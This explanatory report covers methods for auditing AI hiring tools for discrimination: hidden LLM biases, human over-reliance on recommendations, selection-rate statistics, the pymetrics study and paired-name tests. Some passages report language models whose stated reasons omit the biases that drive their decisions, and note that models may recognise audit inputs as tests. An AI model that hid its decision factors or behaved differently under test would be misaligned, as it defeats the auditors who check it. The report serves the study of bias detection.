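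Seven models were tested on 1,336 pairings of CVs with a job description for a software engineer. Five models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish without giving this as a reason, although the job description did not ask for any language. A recruiter looking for references to race or sex would probably not think to check for a preference for Spanish speakers.

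Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic characteristics much more often, with one race-related feature appearing in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But mentioning a characteristic does not prove that it influenced the decision. In loan cases, Grok's answers sometimes noted an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. Its hiring decisions also showed some racial preferences that its answers did not mention, so its stated reasons were incomplete.

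The search method can test only the details that the language model suggests, and changing one detail may unintentionally change others. When the researchers instructed a model to secretly apply certain biases in loan decisions, the method detected 85% of them. It still provides much better evidence than the stated reasons alone, because it compares the model's decisions on different versions of the same application. The omission of the cause from the stated reasons is a technical problem, so an employer could publish every stated reason and still not reveal the cause.

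### Human reviewers who follow the system

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men, and two were men from one other group, which was Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose the fifth applicant, so every remaining choice included two men from one group and one from the other.

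Each participant completed one round without AI recommendations, then three rounds, in random order, with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how strongly three real models had favoured White applicants. Some participants saw this bias reversed. The severe recommendations always favoured one group.

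The table shows how often participants chose two White applicants in 1,526 rounds covering 16 occupations, half of them high-status jobs such as construction manager and half low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White applicants 74–77% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured White applicants 24–26% of the time | 25% | 23% |
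| Always favoured White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices stayed close to the recommendations, whichever group the system favoured. Under moderate bias, participants' selection rates did not differ significantly from the system's. Some of the comparisons between moderate bias and no bias were not significant either, so the evidence is strongest for severely biased recommendations. Participants resisted those slightly but still followed them in at least 85% of rounds.

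Some conditions weakened the effect. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant, a severe bias shifted choices by only about 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, such as favouring White men for high-status jobs, but by about 49 points when it went against them. Rating the recommendations as poor did not reliably protect participants either. For high-status jobs, those who did so were still about 45 points less likely to favour White applicants when the system always recommended the other group. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main result.

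All participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily someone associates racial groups with high or low status, either before or after screening applicants. Those who took it before screening made less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, for example, they favoured Black or Hispanic applicants about 13 points more often. The overall effect of the order was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Neither participants' test scores nor their hiring experience helped predict their choices.

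Participants in the experiment had little time to choose among four similar applicants, so the system's recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie, and they faced no penalty for following it. They also had little chance to recognise the bias, because each saw only one severely biased round. Even a system that picked two of the four qualified men at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. A recruiter who saw hundreds of recommendations could notice a pattern, but only by keeping track of them.

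In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission group, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, unlike Wilson's participants. People who ignore a system's advice do not pass on its bias, but they may apply their own. In a later summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

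Asking reviewers to be more careful would therefore be a weak safeguard. The ICO requires meaningful human involvement for every applicant if an employer wants to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. But even careful reading of each application would not show how the system treats groups, because that requires comparing many decisions.

### Changes that make an audit out of date

An audit describes the system the auditor tested. A vendor can later replace the language model or edit the standing prompt without changing anything recruiters see. If the vendor rents the model from another company, that company may also change it, possibly without the vendor noticing. The employer would then be relying on an audit of a system it no longer uses.

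The evidence for this risk is indirect, because none of these studies followed a commercial product through an unannounced change. But the Meta test by Karvonen and Marks showed how much a changed prompt can affect the results, and they found biases in the same direction when they used details about General Motors and Palantir. Arcuschin and colleagues found that different models given the same CVs had different unstated biases. A new prompt or model could therefore introduce or remove a disparity after an audit.

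An annual audit can miss such a change for months, and it may use data that is even older. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that New York's law does not specify the period or place from which audit data must come. The paper recommends using only data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. Even recent data would be misleading if the vendor changed the model a week before the audit and most of the decisions came from the old version.

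A vendor knows when it edits its prompt, so if it doesn't tell employers, it has chosen not to, perhaps to protect a trade secret or avoid paying for another audit. An employer can use its contract to require the vendor to report prompt changes. It can also submit the same test applications every month and investigate if the scores shift, although the model may score them differently from real applications if it detects that they are tests.

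## Auditing outcomes: comparing selection rates

An outcome audit compares how often a system selected real applicants from each group. The auditor needs a record of who applied, which groups they belong to and what the system decided, but doesn't need access to the model, the prompt or the training data. The result depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. A vendor can pass when the auditor combines applicants for all its jobs, yet fail badly when some of those jobs are checked separately.

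### Calculating a disparity

The auditor first chooses which decision to audit, such as a recommendation or an invitation to interview. If the system produces scores, the auditor should apply the employer's own cut-off, because another cut-off would give different selection rates. The auditor also chooses which applicants to count together, such as those for one job at one employer, those for all of an employer's jobs, or everyone a vendor has scored. The auditor should make both choices before seeing any results, because an auditor who tries enough combinations will probably find one that passes.

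Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and every applicant is Black or White. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who were recommended, then divides the lower rate by the higher one.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 420 of 600 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.86 for White applicants |
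| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 480 of 800 (60%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.90 for White applicants |

In the pooled figures, the system recommended Black applicants at a slightly higher rate than White applicants. In finance, however, it recommended them at only three-fifths of the White rate. The pooled figures don't show this because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the system recommended most people and favoured Black applicants.

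The next step is to check whether chance could explain the gap in finance. The usual method is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (*b* − *w*) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)].

Here *b* and *w* are the selection rates of Black and White applicants, *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the selection rate of everyone together. The part after the division sign is the typical size of gap that chance would produce if the system treated both groups alike. In finance, *p* is 360 ÷ 800 = 0.45, so

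z = (0.30 − 0.50) ÷ √[0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/600)] ≈ −0.20 ÷ 0.041 ≈ −4.9.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. A z as extreme as −4.9 would occur by chance less than once in a million audits.

American practice treats a disparity as adverse impact if it is statistically significant and the impact ratio is below 0.8. The warehouse job meets only the first condition. Its z is about 3.3, so the lower rate for White applicants is unlikely to be due to chance, but its impact ratio is 0.86. The insurer that interviewed 10% of its female applicants and 18% of its male applicants meets both conditions, with a ratio of 0.56 and a z of about −2.2.

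Small employers rarely have enough applicants for a gap in selection rates to reach statistical significance. If a system recommends 9 of 30 Black applicants and 15 of 30 White ones, the impact ratio is again 0.60, but z is only about −1.6. If the system's true rates were 30% and 50%, an audit of 30 people from each group would find a significant gap only about a third of the time. An employer would need roughly 93 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

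A confidence interval describes this uncertainty better than the words "not significant". The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.31 to 1.15 for the small employer, and from 0.48 to 0.75 for the finance job. The small employer's data are therefore compatible with both severe discrimination and none. The employer could combine several years of applications for the same job, provided the system had not changed over that period.

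A vendor that tests hundreds of jobs will get some false alarms by chance. If it tested 800 jobs and its system treated two groups alike in all of them, about 40 would still have a z-score beyond ±1.96. The four-fifths condition would remove some of these false alarms. But if there are more than two groups, comparing each with the most selected group will produce more false alarms, because that group ranks highest partly by chance.

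With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, no more than about 5% of the results that the auditor accepts should be false alarms, on average. The auditor converts each z into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its own threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the auditor accepts the first three results. Without the correction, the auditor would also have accepted the fourth, which is below 0.05.

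### Four million applications at pymetrics

The vendor pymetrics, which sells game-based assessments to large employers, gave independent researchers an unusually large set of results to test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022. They came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

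Applicants for these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 people who already do the job from that of random profiles in its database. The model therefore learns to recognise people who play like an employer's current staff. It gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score at least 0.5.

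The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average. The researchers did not see whom the employers hired, but they consider anyone without a recommendation very likely to be rejected, since a position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

The models never received an applicant's name or race. When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. Black applicants had the lowest rate, with an impact ratio of 52.5 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 0.90. Testing each position separately gave a different result, shown here after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

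| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The number of positions tested varies because some had too little data on race. Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

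The disparities in these positions were large. Black people sent them 39,986 applications, and 11,513 more would have succeeded if Black applicants had been selected at the rate of the most selected group, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Asian people sent 115,317 applications, and 29,320 more would have succeeded by the same comparison, an average gap of about 25 points.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to an affected position. In the paper, that figure is a share of applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

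Grouping positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematics, 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, but the occupation's overall impact ratio was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an overall ratio below that threshold for any race, and only eight of its positions had enough data to test for Black applicants.

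The researchers explain the effect of pooling with a case much like the invented one, in which high selection rates for warehouse jobs cancel low ones for finance jobs. The published figures do not show how much cancelling occurred. Black applicants still had the lowest pooled rate of the four groups, so dilution may have mattered more than cancelling. About three-quarters of their applications went to positions without a finding of adverse impact, which raised their average.

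The study measured disparities but did not test their causes. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that how people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having applicants inflate balloons that may pop, and Bana pointed out that someone at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. She also suspects that the employees used as positive examples were not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require data on those employees and on how each game affected the scores.

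The researchers also could not tell whether fairer models would have met the employers' needs equally well, so the results do not show whether any employer broke the law.

### Why earlier audits found nothing

pymetrics had a better reputation for fairness than most vendors. It published its own results and released its bias-testing software for anyone to use. In the summer of 2020 it also opened its code to a team from Northeastern University, which reported its findings in Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The company paid for this audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received the money before they delivered any findings.

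Before launching a model, pymetrics tested it on a sample of past players, typically more than 10,000, with an equal proportion from each racial group. The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the model. They then supplied manipulated data about an employer's staff to try to produce a biased model, and the software either corrected the bias or stopped. A data scientist could in principle have bypassed the test, but had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions, which a colleague reviewed.

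The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presented the case as an example of accountable AI done well. The auditors' conclusion is compatible with the later findings because the two studies tested different people. The 2020 audit excluded results for real applicants, and a model can have an impact ratio of 0.85 in a general sample but 0.70 among applicants for one job. This could happen at a bank, for example, if its White applicants played more like its staff than White players in general did.

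The auditors recognised that the sample might not represent applicants. They took some reassurance from the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but checking this was also outside the audit. pymetrics (2023) repeated that it conducted "frequent checks" after launch. The published studies do not show whether those checks detected any of the 82 positions or, if they did, how long the models stayed in use.

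Pymetrics chose the most accurate model that passed the fairness test, which may have made failures more likely. If greater accuracy tends to come with a larger disparity, the chosen model will often only just pass. A model with a ratio of 0.81 in the sample could fall below 0.80 with a slightly different group of applicants.

Another weakness in the company's own bias testing was pooled data. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes one test that used data from several customers, and Bana told Smith that earlier research had averaged results across positions. Bommasani and colleagues say New York's official guidance on bias audits also appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

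Bana said the results also differed because earlier research covered far fewer positions and because some of those were overseas, where American employment law may not apply. But the new data are international too. Only 16% of the applicants gave the United States as their country, over half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The study therefore applies an American standard to many jobs that American law may not cover.

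Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). The data agreement allowed pymetrics to have the researchers describe any corrective steps in their publications, and the paper describes none. The agreement also gave pymetrics 30 days to review the paper and remove confidential information, but no power to block the findings.

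### Missing answers and estimated race

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it, and could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They expect their totals to be too low because they miss some affected applicants and positions, which is a good reason to treat 82 positions as a minimum. The figure of 10.62% could be too high or too low, since the other 974 positions may have been better or worse than those tested.

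Much of the data is probably missing because of employers' choices. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and the company told its auditors in 2020 that over 75% of players completed the demographic survey. Applicants received the survey straight after the games, so rejection is unlikely to have discouraged them from answering, and any resulting distortion should be small. But employers that allowed the survey may have been more careful about discrimination than those that did not.

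An auditor can also estimate a missing race from an applicant's name and address, which statisticians call imputation. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names and did not attempt it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census data on the race of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Say that half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

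(0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8.

The auditor can count this applicant as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a White person, or as one Black person. Either method can give the wrong impact ratio, and the size of the error depends on how the system discriminates.

Imagine 1,000 applicants who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and another 1,000 who each have a 20% chance, with everyone else White. The system recommends 34% of the first set and 46% of the second. Using the probabilities as weights, the auditor estimates these selection rates:

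Black applicants: (0.8 × 34%) + (0.2 × 46%) = 36.4%

White applicants: (0.2 × 34%) + (0.8 × 46%) = 43.6%.

The estimated impact ratio is about 0.83. If the auditor instead labels everyone in the first set Black and everyone in the second set White, the estimate is 34 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.74. But at least two different systems could have produced these results.

| What the system does | True impact ratio | Estimate using probabilities | Estimate using the likelier label |
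|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 30% of Black and 50% of White applicants in both sets | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Recommends 34% of everyone in the first set and 46% of everyone in the second | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The auditor cannot use the imputed data to tell these systems apart. Probabilities measure the disparity correctly for a system that responds only to the name or address, such as one that favours short commutes. They understate the disparity when race affects the decision in some other way, as it may through game play. Labels make the first system look better than it is and the second look worse. Collecting the stated race of even a few hundred applicants would help the auditor decide which estimate to trust.

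### Black women and other combined groups

In the pymetrics data, 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact on women and 0.10% on men, so testing by sex alone would have raised little concern. Splitting each racial group by sex made the disparities look more widespread.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.62% | 25.87% |
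| Black women | 8.48% | 43.84% |
| Black men | 9.67% | 35.43% |

About 39% of all applications from Black women and men went to positions with adverse impact on their group when the researchers tested by race and sex together, compared with 26% when they tested by race alone. Part of the increase comes from the change in comparison group. If a system recommends 60% of White women and 56% of White men, the overall White rate is between the two, but the combined test compares Black women with White women, at 60%. The most selected combination of race and sex always has a rate at least as high as the most selected race, so the impact ratios tend to fall.

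Black women sent a larger share of their applications to affected positions than Black men did, even though the models recommended Black women slightly more often overall (53.0% versus 52.0%). The paper does not explain this. Perhaps a few positions with many female applicants had large disparities. The share of affected positions may have fallen because splitting the groups left fewer people in each, which makes statistical significance harder to reach.

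The 2020 audit left out combined groups, such as Black women, by agreement. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain that pymetrics was interested in testing these groups, but American regulators did not recognise them as protected categories. If the company had chosen a less accurate model to treat Black women more fairly, it might have faced a legal challenge for going beyond the regulations. An auditor can still measure the disparity.

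### Weaknesses of the four-fifths rule

The same difference in scores can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart.

| Selection rate of the higher-scoring group | Selection rate of the other group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

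An employer that becomes more selective can therefore fail the rule without any change to the model. pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. The auditors recalculated one model's results at other cut-offs and found that it still passed up to about the 80th percentile. A client that accepted only the top 10% could not have relied on the company's test.

The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when selection rates are high. A system that recommends 98% of White applicants and 80% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.82 and passes, yet it rejects Black applicants ten times as often. When selection rates are very low, a system can fail because of a gap of one percentage point, since rates of 2% and 3% give a ratio of 0.67. Publishing the selection rates and the number of applicants alongside the ratio would let readers judge such cases.

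Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that building a product around the four-fifths rule may put compliance ahead of other ideas of fairness, such as requiring scores to predict job performance equally well for every group. A vendor could meet the rule by recommending more people from a group almost at random, which would satisfy an outcome audit but do little for the group's strongest applicants.

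### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for people whom the pymetrics models had declined to recommend for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions. If each position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, and the decisions were independent, the share would be only

0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

The researchers made this comparison more precisely by using each position's actual rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21, were rejected from all ten. That figure is less certain because the group is small, as 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

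Some repeated rejections were unavoidable because pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two positions with the same model got the same score. But few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so reused game results probably caused more of them. pymetrics stored an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect every application during that time. Models that gave similar weight to the same games would then tend to reject the same people.

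Bommasani and colleagues compared this with a field experiment by Kline and co-authors, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening.

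The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and co-authors designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Many employers would tend to reject a weak applicant even if each made its own decision without software. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability and acknowledge that this limits the finding. The data show that rejections were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from employers sharing a vendor.

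A simulation makes it less likely that these applicants were unsuitable for every job. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants with other employers' models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. People do not apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated people applying only to positions that attracted overlapping groups of applicants. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

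Testing each position separately would not reveal this pattern, because the same people could fail everywhere even if every position had equal selection rates for all groups. An employer could not find it in its own records either, because detecting it requires following the same applicant from one employer to the next. Usually only the vendor has the data to do that.

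## Auditing by paired tests: changing only the applicant's identity

An outcome audit compares different people, so differences in their qualifications may explain any gap it finds. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the signal of identity and keeping the rest of the application the same. Any consistent difference in the decisions must come from that signal. Collier ran such a test with one applicant at St George's, but measuring a small gap takes hundreds or thousands of pairs.

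### Experiments on human employers

Social scientists used paired tests on people long before anyone used them on language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under distinctively Black or White names. According to Gao and colleagues, employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with White names, an impact ratio of about 0.67.

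*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) found that the 108 large companies in its experiment contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with white names. (The 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues use as their benchmark is the gap within the same employer and occupation.) The gap varied greatly between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but some favoured women and others favoured men, so the gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, also reports no significant difference for applicants who listed an LGBTQ+ club or gender-neutral pronouns.

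Audits of software reuse the name lists, the random assignment of names and often the CVs from earlier hiring audits. The variation between companies matters for these audits too, because two employers with the same model can write different prompts, and an average over both could hide opposite biases.

Software is easier to test than a recruiter in one respect, because an auditor can submit exactly the same CV under two names and see the score as well as the decision. A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless someone has built that in. A recruiter who received the same CV under two names would become suspicious, so field experiments vary the CVs and compare averages. But field experiments test an employer's whole process, while most software audits test a model with a prompt that the researchers wrote.

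### CVs and identity signals

An auditor needs CVs from borderline candidates, because changing the name cannot change the decision on someone the system would accept or reject regardless. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a public set of tests for AI decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, includes 24 hiring profiles of varying strength. One Claude model advanced 99.3% of the strong candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the weak ones.

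Paired tests usually signal race through the applicant's name, but names suggest more than race. Morla and colleagues asked four models and ten people to identify the race each name was meant to convey, and all of them succeeded. Raters also inferred social class from the names. Two of the models judged the Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names. A hiring system that penalizes Hispanic names could therefore be penalizing applicants for seeming to be immigrants.

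Using many names per group keeps one unusual name from determining the result. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a CV-screening model called JEV, found small biases when names signaled the applicant's group. It used only two names per group, so its results may depend on which names the researchers picked. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group.

Keita and colleagues also added pronouns, titles such as "Mrs.", memberships and languages, then checked whether four models could identify the group each CV was meant to represent. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not identify the group. Comparing the Black and White versions therefore partly means comparing a recognisably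 Black applicant with one whose background is unknown.

Stronger signals also change the abilities shown on the CV. Membership of a society for Black engineers is a professional activity, and a second language may be useful to an employer. An auditor can reduce this problem by adding an equivalent item to the other version of the CV, such as membership of a general engineering society. Auditors need signals of this kind to test for age and disability discrimination, because a name barely indicates age and doesn't indicate disability.

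### Choosing the decision format

The auditor should use the employer's own prompt, since details about the company can change the gap considerably. The form of the answer also matters, as *Can AI Judge You?* found using 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law and medicine. For each job, the researchers started with a CV that had every required qualification, then made versions by removing up to three of these or adding up to three preferred qualifications. Four models judged each CV 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model judged the CV less favourably after three required qualifications were removed.

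| Model | Yes-or-no decision | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

Nemotron's yes-or-no decisions hardly changed when qualifications were missing, so they probably would not have changed with the applicant's name either. An auditor who found no gap in these decisions would have learned little. If the employer uses yes-or-no decisions, the auditor has to test them, but should also check that they change when the qualifications do.

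To test for bias, the researchers compared the scores each model gave the same CV under 80 names. Half the names had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects. The researchers found no significant overall difference between the two groups of names in any model, but individual scores could differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave a software CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected group's surname, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron produced a 23-point gap in the opposite direction on a legal CV. With so many comparisons, some large gaps will appear by chance, so these two examples are weak evidence of how a model treats a group.

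A parallel test used American name data for ten groups, men and women of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian background. It found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron and none in the other three models. Nemotron gave one orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Even if similar models have passed the same test, an employer cannot assume that its own model is unbiased.

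### Counting the pairs that differ

Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo is a simple example of the analysis. The gap of 2.12 percentage points came from 1,396 split pairs, in which the two names got different answers: 953 favoured the White-coded name and 443 the Black-coded one. If the model had no preference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and each name would win about 698. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split. With *b* for the pairs that favour one name and *c* for those that favour the other, the statistic is

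χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (953 − 443 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Any result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance does not plausibly explain a result of 186.

Pairing makes the test more precise because differences between CVs cancel out. The standard error of the gap, its typical chance error, is about 0.15 points. If the two names had been on different CVs, it would have been about 0.26, and the researchers would have needed nearly three times as many applications for the same precision.

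The four pairs for each job advertisement are not fully independent, because a model that scores strictly for one advertisement will do so in all four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time from a new random sample of advertisements, keeping each advertisement's four pairs together. The resulting 95% interval, 1.82 to 2.43 points, is almost the same as the interval calculated as if the pairs were independent.

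A small gap can produce a large test statistic. In the race test, the newer model with the fewest split pairs had 547, and even for that model a gap of about 0.2 points would be significant. Auditors should report the gap and its interval along with the test result.

A small statistic also does not mean that names had no effect. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in almost 12% of pairs, but the differences nearly cancelled out, so its statistic is only 0.5. McNemar's test can detect a preference for one group but not a model that responds to names inconsistently. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem when they had four models write nearly a million CV summaries under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. When a language model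 then made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made its decisions less stable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

An auditor can find out how much of this instability names cause by submitting some applications twice, unchanged. If GPT-oss-120b also gave different answers to 12% of identical pairs, its split decisions would be ordinary variation. If it did so for only 2%, names would cause most of the split decisions.

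### Telling bias from ordinary variation

Morla and colleagues sent the same request to a model three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and got two different decisions. They therefore repeated the requests in AgentFairBench two or three times, for 7,909 decisions in total by three Claude models and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each profile appeared under names for six groups: Black, White and Hispanic men and women.

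In an earlier draft, the researchers mistook noise for bias. They had measured the spread between a profile's highest and lowest scores across the six groups, compared it with the difference between two identical runs, and found that the spread was 2.4 times as large. But the range of six random numbers is larger on average than the difference between two. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, then on average

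two identical runs differ by 1.13 × 4 ≈ 4.5 points

six identical runs span 2.53 × 4 ≈ 10.1 points.

With no bias, the ratio would still be about 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.4. A fair test compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six identical runs.

The corrected analysis also tests whether the same groups consistently score higher. The program shuffles the six group labels among each profile's scores, recalculates the group averages and records the gap between the highest and the lowest. It does this 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. The researchers ran this test on 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. Four remained significant after correction for multiple tests, all in hiring and one from Llama. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

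The effect is small, at most about a third of the standard deviation between identical requests, but it could still matter near a cut-off. In one of the four combinations, a Claude model advanced 50.0% of the White men's applications and 64.6% of the Black women's, an impact ratio of 0.77. The benchmark had only 24 hiring profiles and five names per group, so a few unusual names could have produced these results. The direction of the effect is somewhat more convincing than the individual results, because White men's names also came last overall in each half of the profiles when the researchers analysed them separately.

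### List order and recognition of the test

Some audits show a model several applicants at once, which can change which groups it appears to favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge 600 invented requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian names over White ones. When they ranked requests side by side, however, they put Asian names 0.067 positions lower than White names on average.

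Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3), using profiles from AgentFairBench under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications. For each combination of domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

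In the ranking task, the first application on the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two is uncertain, so position mattered about as much as identity or more. *Can AI Judge You?* found the opposite order effect. All four of its models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always lists the White-named applicant first could therefore mistake an order effect for racial bias in either direction. To prevent this, each name has to appear equally often in each position.

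A model may also detect that it is being tested when it receives the same CV four times under different names. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the requests they had sent earlier and asked what those requests were for. The answers depended on whether the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as an option.

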